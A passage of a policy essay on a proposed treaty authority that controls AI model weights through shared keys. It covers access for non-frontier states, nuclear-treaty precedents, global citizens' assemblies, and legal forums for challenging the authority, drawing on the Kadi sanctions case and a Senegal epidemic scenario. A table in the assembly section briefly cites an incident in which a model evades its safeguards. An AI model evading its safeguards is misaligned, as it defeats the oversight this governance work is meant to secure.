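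These states would find information more convincing if they could check some of it themselves. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for every AI chip, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. Countries outside both blocs could then trust the chip as long as they trusted the blocs not to collude. But a country like India or Brazil would worry about collusion between Washington and Beijing.

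Laboratories in non-frontier states could instead help test finished chips chosen at random. If inspectors tested one chip in a thousand, the chance of catching at least one of n tampered chips would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 63 percent if 1,000 chips have been tampered with, but less than 10 percent if 100 have. Aarne and Petrie warn that a single compromised device might be enough to steal a model, so random testing would be good at exposing large-scale cheating but poor at preventing theft.

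A right to request release would let a government start a case itself, whereas in the schemes proposed so far, the developer applies. Under those schemes, if an American company saw no profit in offering a medical model in Malawi, the authority would never consider whether to release it there. With this right, Malawi's health ministry could ask for a controlled deployment, and the council would have to decide by a deadline. The treaty would also need to require the developer to cooperate on fair terms, or the authority could approve a deployment that nobody would supply.

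The procedure for states that build no frontier models would have to be simple. In 2003 members of the World Trade Organization agreed to let countries without drug factories import copies of patented medicines made for them abroad. Only Rwanda is known to have received medicine this way, when it imported an HIV drug from Canada in 2008. Critics blame the complicated procedure for how little the system has been used.

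Guaranteed access goes further, because a state would not need a favorable decision each time. The cheapest version Stauffacher proposes is to help countries adapt open models, whose weights anyone can download, to their own languages, farms and clinics. A key authority exists to stop the most powerful weights from circulating freely, so it is compatible with this proposal only if its threshold is high. Stauffacher would apply binding rules only to systems that used at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations in training and were far more capable than earlier ones. Non-frontier states could then always use open models below that threshold, though they would remain behind the frontier.

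States would need computing power as well as permission to use locked models. Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's most powerful supercomputers, according to the World Internet Conference. Stauffacher suggests regional facilities under shared control, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. These would be safer for their users than a remote service run from Virginia, which the US government could cut off whatever the authority decided. A share of the profits, such as the equity MacAskill would give to states in good standing, would provide those states with money but no control over supply.

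### What happened to the nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known exchange of restraint for benefits. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and provided for help with it, and Article VI committed all parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament.

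IAEA inspectors check that the weaker side keeps its promises, which were specific, but nobody inspects the stronger side's progress on its vaguer ones. Stauffacher notes that many governments in the Global South think the promise of peaceful technology was never properly kept. The IAEA does help poorer members, for instance with cancer treatment, but the main exporters of nuclear equipment formed their own group in the 1970s to decide what to sell and to whom. In 2008 that group opened civilian nuclear trade to India, which had never joined the treaty and had tested nuclear weapons. States that had kept their promises for decades had reason to question what they had gained by doing so.

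The record on disarmament is mixed. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than 80 percent since its peak in the 1980s, but all five nuclear powers in the treaty still have some, and the last agreement limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

The states without nuclear weapons once had a way to apply pressure, because the parties were due to decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely in return for further promises, including a treaty banning nuclear tests. Negotiators finished the test ban the following year, but it has never taken effect because several states whose ratification it needs have not ratified it.

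The treaty survived the disappointment. North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal, probably because most states are still safer if their neighbours have no bomb. But the disappointment still did damage. Brazil has refused to accept stricter inspections until the nuclear powers do more to disarm. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

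A key authority could make the same mistake by binding non-frontier states at once while promising them access to models later. Stauffacher argues that access has to be "real, funded, and early". The treaty could require frontier states to pay for regional computing before restrictions on other states took effect, and it could expire after ten years unless most non-frontier members voted to renew it. It would also need an equivalent of Article VI. If American and Chinese laboratories could use locked models internally while everyone else waited, the other members would be bound by a commitment that the strongest members had not made.

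### Can governments speak for their people?

All these instruments give power to governments. Burnham says that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", but several G20 members, including China and Saudi Arabia, do not hold competitive national elections. Some governments would want a model for purposes their citizens fear. For example, an interior ministry might request the release of a model that is good at identifying faces in crowds, and the people in those crowds would have no say in the government's vote.

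Elected governments have a better claim to represent the public, though few voters choose a party for its policy on AI keys. Still, only governments can sign the treaty, pay for it and send police to guard a data centre. Civil society groups can speak for people whom governments ignore, but they are unelected. The public would therefore need a way to judge the authority that doesn't depend only on governments. Members of the public could be chosen for this by lottery, which neither governments nor campaigners could easily control.

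### The case for a global citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lottery to resemble the wider population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, have argued for a global assembly on AI since at least 2023, when they and Andrew Sorota wrote *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*.

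*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares the AI race to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two powers, racing ahead is worth 7 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Slowing down then makes sense for a power only if it thinks the other is more than 70 percent likely to slow down too.

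Landemore and Tang conclude that rivals need assurance more than coercion. Assurance requires a way to verify what each side is doing and a witness everyone believes. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. But evaluators are unlikely to reassure a rival government if the laboratory hires them and sets the standards they use. Landemore and Tang think an assembly that represented humanity, independent of laboratories and governments, could be a more credible witness.

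An assembly would help with only part of this problem. Its members could not find a secret training run, so they would depend on inspectors for the facts. But people might trust them more than officials to decide what those facts meant, for example whether a laboratory's excuse for a missed inspection was reasonable.

It would also distribute influence very differently from any voting rule governments are likely to accept. If 1,000 members were chosen in proportion to population, about 180 would come from India, 170 from China and 40 from the United States. Nearly 800 would come from outside the two main frontier states.

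Landemore fears there may be too little time to organise such an assembly first. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month earlier, she proposes three stages. AI companies would first ask their users what they want from the technology, since ChatGPT alone has more than a billion users a month. Smaller groups would then debate the results online. National assemblies and referendums would follow, and finally a global assembly convened by the UN. The resulting "constitution" would be about as binding as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce directly but governments and campaigners cite.

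The opening stage would be a bad fit for a key authority, because the companies seeking permission to release models would run the consultation on those models. Landemore admits that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity and that AI models can distort the opinions they summarise. According to Stauffacher, roughly a third of the world's people are still offline, concentrated in the poorest countries.

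### What earlier assemblies achieved

The OECD had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes them. In 2024 Taiwan held one on fraudulent online advertisements made with AI. Tang, who was the minister in charge, says the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people who matched the population statistically. They sat at virtual tables of ten, and an idea went forward only if its author could persuade the other nine. Taiwan passed a law against online fraud later that year. Tang is not a neutral witness, but the case shows that ordinary people can deal with a technical subject.

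Deliberation can also work across borders. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Landemore considers this proof that large-scale deliberation is possible, although Meta chose the subject and was free to ignore the answers.

Getting anyone to act on the results has been harder. France's president promised to pass on the proposals of a 2019–20 climate convention "without filter", but then dropped or weakened many of them. The Conference on the Future of Europe brought together 800 randomly chosen citizens from 27 countries in 2021. In response, the European Parliament asked for a convention to change the EU's treaties, but national governments did not call one. AI companies have also been selective. In 2023 Anthropic used the views of about 1,000 Americans to write principles for an experimental model, which was less biased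 than the standard one in some areas. Landemore complains that a small internal team still wrote the company's new principles in January 2026.

### Mandate, secrecy and speed

The objections to an assembly depend on what it would be asked to do. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* separates four tasks, which can be matched to the work of a key authority:

| Task | Suitable for an assembly? | Example at a key authority |
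|---|---|---|
| Deciding which values matter and how much risk is acceptable | Yes | Setting the criteria for releases |
| Diagnosing a technical incident | No | Finding out why a model evaded its safeguards |
| Responding to an emergency | Only by setting limits in advance | Deciding when the director may suspend a model |
| Reviewing whether officials acted properly | Yes | Examining last year's refusals |

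This division deals with most of the objection about speed. An assembly that met for several weekends would be far too slow to suspend a dangerous model, but it could decide beforehand how long a suspension could last without a council vote. It would have to meet regularly, since criteria written for one generation of models might not suit the next.

Secrecy is a harder problem, especially for reviews. Judging whether a refusal was justified may require evidence about how to misuse the model, which would be too dangerous to show to all 1,000 members. A few members, chosen by a second lottery, could see the evidence and tell the others whether it supported the decision. But they would need security clearance, and if their own governments granted it, they could exclude anyone they disliked. To prevent that, the authority would have to do its own vetting, but frontier states might then refuse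 to share their most sensitive material.

One objection is that members chosen by lottery lack a mandate, because nobody elected them and nobody can vote them out. A fair lottery gives everyone an equal chance of being chosen, but it does not show that the people not chosen agree with the outcome. Irish voters approved abortion reform in 2018 after a citizens' assembly recommended it. In 2024 they rejected two constitutional changes on family and care by large majorities, although another assembly had called for reform in the same areas. The government had altered that assembly's wording, so the vote was an imperfect test of whether the public agreed with its recommendations.

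An assembly that advised the authority would need less of a mandate than one that gave it orders. The council could keep the final decision but be required to answer each of the assembly's recommendations in writing within 60 days. It could reject a recommendation only by a recorded vote, so the public would know which governments were responsible.

Members would also need protection from their own governments and employers. Someone chosen by lottery in China might be afraid to criticise a Chinese model, and an American who worked for an AI company might fear for their job. A secret ballot would let both vote freely, but they would still have to be careful about what they said in the discussion.

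## Where could a complaint against the authority be heard?

Under existing law, probably no forum could give a binding answer in time to a complaint against an authority over AI model keys. National courts usually have to dismiss cases against international organisations, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) decides cases only between states. The founders would therefore have to create a forum in the treaty. Its hardest task would be to review evidence that governments want to keep secret. European judges faced that problem in the long case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the United Nations had listed as an associate of Al-Qaeda.

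### Who might complain

| Complainant | Example | What they would want |
|---|---|---|
| Member state | The authority refuses to release a model that the state's hospitals need | A new decision, quickly |
| Developer | The authority keeps a company's model locked while a competitor's goes on sale | Release, or money for lost sales |
| Person harmed | A criminal uses a released model to attack a hospital, or a patient dies after the hospital's licence lapses | Compensation and an admission of fault |
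| Dismissed official | The members remove a key holder who refused to obey a government | Reinstatement or lost pay |

The authority's own officials would have the best chance of a hearing, because most international organisations accept the jurisdiction of a staff tribunal. People harmed by a release would have the worst chance, because they would have no contract with the authority, might not know which model caused the damage, and would normally have to sue in a national court.

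### Why national courts usually cannot help

International organisations have immunity so that one member's courts cannot control a body that belongs to all its members. Without immunity, a judge in Texas could order the authority to release a model while a judge in Beijing forbade the release. But immunity also protects an organisation that has done serious harm.

In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti, downstream of a UN base that housed peacekeepers from Nepal. Sewage from the base had very probably contaminated a river. The epidemic killed about 10,000 people and made some 800,000 ill. The UN's agreement with Haiti provided for a commission to hear claims against the mission, but nobody set it up. Lawyers for 5,000 victims asked the UN for compensation in 2011. The UN replied in February 2013 that the claims were "not receivable", because considering them would mean reviewing political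 and policy matters.

The victims sued in New York that October. A 1946 convention gives the UN immunity and obliges it to provide a way to settle private claims. The victims argued that the UN could not rely on the immunity after breaking that obligation. An appeals court rejected this argument in August 2016, holding that the immunity did not depend on whether the UN had met that obligation. In December the Secretary-General apologised, and the UN proposed a $400 million plan to fight cholera and help the victims, but governments contributed only a small part of the money.

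A key authority's treaty could avoid this result by making immunity conditional on a working claims body. If the authority had not set one up by a fixed date, national courts could hear the claims.

The US Supreme Court took a narrower view of immunity in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). The corporation, which is part of the World Bank Group and finances private companies, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen said the plant had polluted their air and water. A 1945 US law gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments, and the corporation argued that this meant the almost complete immunity governments had in 1945. The Court ruled 7–1 that it meant the immunity governments have now, which excludes many commercial activities.

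The villagers still lost, because lower courts held that their case was based on conduct in India, not on commercial activity in the United States. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in 2022. The Court's earlier ruling would be of limited use against a key authority, because deciding whether to release a model is closer to regulation than to commerce. The Court also noted that an organisation's founding treaty can grant wider immunity.

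European judges have sometimes asked whether a claimant has another way to be heard. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights treated this as important when it upheld the European Space Agency's immunity from an employment claim. In 2013 it upheld the UN's immunity from a claim by relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica, even though they had no other forum in which to pursue the UN.

### What the international forums can order

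The ICJ cannot hear a state's case against an international organisation, but a treaty can allow it to hear appeals from the organisation's decisions. Civil aviation has such a treaty. In October 2017 Qatar complained to the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, that Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had closed their airspace to its aircraft. The four states replied that the real dispute concerned Qatar's alleged support for terrorism, which was outside the council's jurisdiction. The council rejected this objection in June 2018, and the four states appealed to the ICJ.

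On 14 July 2020 the Court dismissed the appeals. It held that the ICAO council could hear a complaint about aviation even if the disagreement was part of a wider political quarrel. This reasoning would help a non-frontier state, because a frontier state could easily argue that a dispute over a locked model was really about national security. But the Court did not rule on whether the closures were lawful, and the council had not decided that question when a political settlement reopened the airspace in January 2021.

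Another weakness of ICAO's system is that its council consists of governments. The council gave no reasons for rejecting the four states' objection, and the ICJ remarked that reasons would help it deal with future appeals. The council first ruled on the substance of a dispute between states in May 2025, when it found Russia responsible for the downing of a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014. Australia and the Netherlands had waited more than three years for the decision, and Russia then appealed to the ICJ.

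The ICJ can also give advisory opinions to UN bodies and agencies that have permission to ask for them. These opinions are not normally binding, but a treaty can require the parties to accept them. A key authority could agree to request an opinion whenever a member challenged a refusal, although the Court usually takes months to answer even an urgent question.

Arbitration is more flexible because a company can take part. The authority could consent to it in the treaty or in each developer's application form, and the arbitrators could make a binding award, as they can in ICANN's Independent Review Process. Some systems provide an emergency arbitrator for cases that cannot wait. At the International Chamber of Commerce, the emergency arbitrator normally has to make an order within 15 days of receiving the file. A developer could still find it hard to enforce an award, because one country's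 courts cannot seize a key share held by another government. The treaty would have to require the key holders to carry out awards.

The World Bank's Inspection Panel is open to people who have no contract with the Bank. The Bank created it in 1993, after protests over a dam it was financing on India's Narmada river. Two or more people who believe the Bank has harmed them by breaking its own policies can ask for an investigation. The three members serve a single five-year term and may never work for the Bank again, so they can't favor it in the hope of another term or a later job there.

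The Panel cannot award compensation or stop a project. It reports to the Bank's board, which decides what to do, but its reports can influence the outcome. The first complaint, in October 1994, concerned the planned Arun III dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project in August 1995 after an investigation. A similar panel at a key authority could examine why a hospital lost its model or how a dangerous model passed its tests. It would need access to classified files, which the Bank's panel rarely needs.

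A staff tribunal can cancel an unlawful dismissal or award money, as one did for José Bustani, but neither remedy guarantees that the official returns to work. In the UN's own system, the organisation can usually pay compensation instead of taking a dismissed employee back, normally up to two years' basic salary. An authority with a similar rule could remove an awkward key holder by paying compensation. A government delegate would not have even that protection, because the government would be the employer.

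### The dispute article in the draft treaty

Article XI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues deals with disputes. Any party can raise a concern about how the agreement is working or whether another party is obeying it. To do so, it notifies the other party, the director and the Executive Council of the United States and China. The other party has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself.

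If that fails, the complaining state can ask the Council to help settle the matter. The Council can have the technical body gather documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include cyberattacks and military strikes.

Scher and colleagues borrowed much of this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention but cut the deadline for an explanation from ten days to five. They hope a quick procedure will persuade states to wait for a ruling before attacking a suspected data centre, but the Council has no deadline. The Convention encourages states to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice, whereas their Article XI names no court.

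The larger gap is that the procedure is designed for complaints by one state about another, so a developer or an injured person cannot use it. A state could use it to challenge an action by the technical body or the Council, but the Council would judge the complaint. The United States or China could also block a finding against itself, since the Council acts by consensus.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier version, has the same deadlines but gives the decision to a majority of a 15-member council. It also lets states appeal to that council or to the director if approval of a training run is excessively delayed. The director is in charge of the staff causing the delay.

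### Kadi and the evidence nobody showed him

On 17 October 2001, a committee of the UN Security Council put Kadi on its sanctions list at the request of the United States. Every UN member then had to freeze his money. The European Union did so through its own regulation, and Kadi challenged the regulation in the EU's courts. A lower court ruled in 2005 that it had almost no power to review a measure that carried out a Security Council decision.

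The EU's highest court disagreed on 3 September 2008. The Court of Justice of the European Communities' *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (2008) explains that the judges reviewed only the European regulation, not the Security Council's resolution. They accepted that the EU could not have warned Kadi beforehand, because he might have moved the money. But in almost seven years, nobody had told him the evidence against him. The judges annulled the regulation as it applied to him.

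The judges left the freeze on Kadi's money in place for up to three months. If they had lifted it at once, he could have put the money beyond reach before the EU corrected its mistake, and the sanctions might still turn out to be justified.

The European Commission used that time to obtain a summary of reasons from the UN committee and send it to Kadi. He replied on 10 November. The Commission decided on 28 November to keep him on the list, and answered his comments on 8 December. In 2010 a lower court annulled this decision too. The Commission, the EU's member governments acting through the Council, and Britain appealed, and lost on 18 July 2013.

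In the final judgment, published by the legal database BAILII, the judges considered five allegations. One was that Kadi had owned companies in Albania that passed money to extremists. The judges found this too vague to answer, because it named no company, date or extremist. The others were specific enough, but the Commission had produced no evidence to support them. It had relied partly on Kadi's decision in 1992 to hire a man with alleged links to Osama bin Laden. The judges thought this might have justified listing Kadi in 2002, but not keeping him listed in 2008. A key authority's refusals should go out of date in the same way, since a test of a model's dangers may mean little after a year of new safeguards.

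### How judges can review a secret

The 2013 judgment also sets out how EU courts should treat evidence that a government wants to withhold from the person it affects. A court could follow the same rules if a key authority suspended a model because classified tests showed that the model could help design a virus.

The authority would have to prove that its reasons were sound, rather than the developer having to prove them wrong. The judges could ask for the test results, and the authority could not cite secrecy to withhold them from the court. The judges would then decide whether the authority had a good reason to hide the results from the developer. If it had no good reason and still refused to disclose them, the judges would ignore the results. If it had a good reason, the judges could give the developer a summary, and would consider how far the developer's inability to dispute the results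 weakened them as evidence. The suspension would stand if the judges upheld at least one reason that was enough to justify it.

These rules are better suited to suspending a model already in use than to approving a first release. Medicines regulators require manufacturers to show that a new drug is safe, and an authority over model keys would probably require developers to show the same for a new model.

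A summary may contain too little detail for the developer to respond. Britain deals with this partly through special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded person. Once they have seen the evidence, they usually cannot discuss the case with that person. In a dispute over a model, the advocate would also need a technical expert to judge whether the tests measured what the authority thought they did.

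The judges could ask independent testers to repeat an experiment on the locked model in a secure building, which was not possible with the 1992 conversation in Kadi's case. If the result did not recur, the authority would have to explain why. Repeating an experiment would not help when the secret was an intelligence report, for example that a terrorist group had bribed someone at the hospital that wanted the model.

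The EU's rules failed in Kadi's case because the Commission did not have the evidence. European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) points out that the Commission had only the UN's summary. The judges could not order Washington to send more evidence, so they never learned whether the suspicions were true. In March 2012, an American judge who had the US Treasury's file upheld a separate American freeze on Kadi's assets, which the Treasury lifted in 2014. The two courts applied different laws, but the contrast shows how much can depend on which court gets the file.

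Kadi won because evidence was missing. The same rule could be dangerous for model keys. If a government knew that a model could help to make a weapon but would not tell the judges how, the judges would have to annul the refusal. They should therefore be able to send the case back for a new decision without ordering a release, much as the European judges kept the freeze on Kadi's assets in place in 2008.

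Kadi had another advantage that an AI developer might lack. His money was in places where European law applied, so annulling a European regulation could free it. A court in Paris could strike down a French law that enforced the authority's decision, but the model would stay locked until enough key holders acted.

### The UN Ombudsperson

The Security Council responded to Kadi's case and others like it by creating the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009. The office reviews requests from people and organisations to be removed from the UN sanctions list that covers Al-Qaeda and, since 2015, Islamic State. It does not review requests about the UN's other sanctions lists.

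The Ombudsperson spends several months collecting information from governments, then questions the person who made the request and sends a report to the sanctions committee. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect automatically after a fixed period, unless all 15 committee members vote to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. One government therefore cannot block a removal in the committee, although a permanent member could still veto it in the Council.

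Kadi used this procedure too. The committee removed him on 5 October 2012, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Deletes Entry of Yasin Abdullah Ezzedine Qadi* (2012). He had been on the list for almost 11 years.

The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) states that, by 26 September 2024, the committee had decided 102 cases that went through the whole procedure. It granted 71 requests, or 70 percent, and denied 31. The granted requests removed 66 people and 28 organisations from the list. These figures suggest that many names did not belong on the list by the time someone checked, though people with strong cases may have been more likely to apply.

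The office had accepted only 111 requests in total. The Ombudsperson thinks many people on the list may not know the procedure exists. Patients who lost access to a model might not know where to complain either, so a key authority should have to tell everyone affected by a refusal how to challenge it.

The procedure is slow. Yassine Chekkouri's case reached the committee on 23 June 2023, and the committee removed him 14 months later. Another request, which failed, took more than 13 months. Some governments also do not cooperate. In these two cases, seven of the states the office asked for information never replied.

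The Ombudsperson has 22 standing arrangements with governments for access to classified material, but no power to demand it. Agreeing the terms in advance saves time once a case begins. A key authority could require every member to sign such an arrangement when it joined, so that no government could start negotiating over access during an emergency.

Applicants now receive a redacted copy of the Ombudsperson's full report, whether they win or lose. Before the Security Council changed the rules in June 2024, they received only a summary. A developer could use such a report to fix the problem that led to a refusal.

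The office is not fully independent. The Ombudsperson works as an "expert on mission" under a consultant-style contract and, in remarks published by the United Nations (2023), told the committee that the post carried no authority to manage the UN staff supporting it. According to the 2024 report, the UN has since allowed more freedom in managing staff, but not full autonomy. The UN's cash shortage has also made it harder to plan interviews with people on the list. The office will close in June 2027 unless the Security Council, whose decisions it examines, renews its mandate.

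Council members could not agree on who should lead the Council's committees in 2026, mainly because of a dispute over the Iran sanctions committee, Massoud (2026) reported in August in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*. The United States also seems to have opposed Colombia's bid to chair the committee on Haiti, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). A similar dispute could stall a review that depended on a committee's positive vote.

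The EU's judges welcomed the UN's improvements but held in 2013 that these still did not amount to judicial protection. A court can declare that a listing was unlawful from the start, which may help restore someone's reputation, whereas the Ombudsperson considers only whether the person belongs on the list now. A developer that had lost a year's sales would want to know whether the original refusal was wrong, because its claim for compensation would depend on that.

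### A medical model in an epidemic

Suppose a new virus is spreading in Senegal, and the country's health ministry asks the authority to release an American model that is unusually good at finding treatments. The authority refuses and tells Senegal that the reasons are classified, because the same model might help someone make the virus more contagious. The table shows what would happen if Senegal took its complaint to each existing type of forum.

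| Forum | Could Senegal complain? | Time, judging by past cases | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National court | Yes, but immunity would probably end the case | 34 months for the Haitian victims to lose | None |
| ICJ | Only against another state | Six weeks for an interim order, years for a judgment | An order to that state |
| Council with appeal to the ICJ | If the treaty copied ICAO's system | 33 months for Qatar to establish jurisdiction | A ruling that another state broke the treaty |
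| Arbitration | If the authority had consented | 15 days for an emergency order, about 21 months at ICANN | A binding award |
| Inspection panel | No, but Senegalese patients could | About nine months for Arun III | A critical report |
| Ombudsperson | If the treaty allowed states to apply | 14 months | A recommendation |
| Staff tribunal | No | – | None |
| Article XI of the draft treaty | Yes | Five days for an explanation, then no deadline | A decision by the United States and China |

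If the model could save 50 lives a week, a six-week wait would lead to 300 preventable deaths. A 14-month wait would lead to about 3,000, if the epidemic lasted that long.

The six-week figure comes from another case that Qatar brought, against the United Arab Emirates in June 2018. The ICJ ordered interim measures that July to protect Qatari families and students, but ruled in 2021 that it had no jurisdiction. Senegal would need a treaty clause that let it sue, because neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction. If a government ignored the judgment, Senegal could ask the Security Council to enforce it, but the United States or China could veto the request. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to obey a judgment in favour of Nicaragua.

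The ICJ is also poorly equipped to handle secrets. In a case it decided in 1949, Britain cited naval secrecy in refusing to produce documents the Court had requested, and the Court could not force it to hand them over. Even if Senegal won an order requiring the United States to deliver its key share, a five-of-seven key would still need four more shares.

Arbitration comes closest to what Senegal needs, provided the arbitrators can see the evidence. A treaty could create a standing list of judges and technical experts with security clearance. Three of them would receive the classified tests within two days of a complaint, have the most important ones repeated, and decide within 15 days.

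They might find that the danger was real but came from the model's ability to design viruses, which Senegal did not need. They could then order a controlled deployment instead of a release. Senegalese scientists would send questions about existing drugs to a guarded data centre, where staff would check the answers before passing them on. Senegal would get much of the benefit in about three weeks, and the authority could stop the service if something went wrong.

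If a government withheld its evidence even from these judges, the refusal could stand for another 30 days and then lapse, but only for a controlled deployment. The government would have to choose between sharing its secret and accepting limited use of the model. Some frontier states would dislike that choice, and this clause might be one of the hardest to negotiate.

### Why releases need review first

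Nobody can recall model weights once they are readable, so a court that later found a release unlawful could offer little except compensation, and a serious attack might cause more damage than the authority could pay for. A complaint against a release is therefore useful mainly before the key holders act.

Under EU rules on government contracts, a public body that has chosen a supplier for a large contract normally has to wait at least ten days before signing, so that losing bidders can challenge the decision while it is still easy to reverse. A key authority could likewise announce each planned release and wait 14 days before asking for the key shares. The machine that combines the shares could enforce the delay, so that key holders could not skip it.

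Someone would also have to object to a release. The developer and the state that applied for it would both want it, and the people it might endanger would probably not know about it. The treaty could provide for a public advocate with security clearance, a small technical staff and a right to challenge any release. Other member states could have the same right, but they might use it to delay a competitor, so the judges should hear all objections together and rule by a fixed date.

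In an epidemic, a 14-day wait would lead to 100 deaths at the rate assumed for Senegal. The wait should therefore apply only to steps the authority could not reverse. A controlled deployment could begin at once and continue while the judges considered whether to hand over the weights.

Review of a refusal can come after the decision, because the authority can still release the model, but it must be quick, since patients may die in the meantime. The authority should also compensate people harmed by a refusal it could not justify. Otherwise it would pay nothing for being too cautious, and its officials would have little reason to answer Senegal before the epidemic was over.
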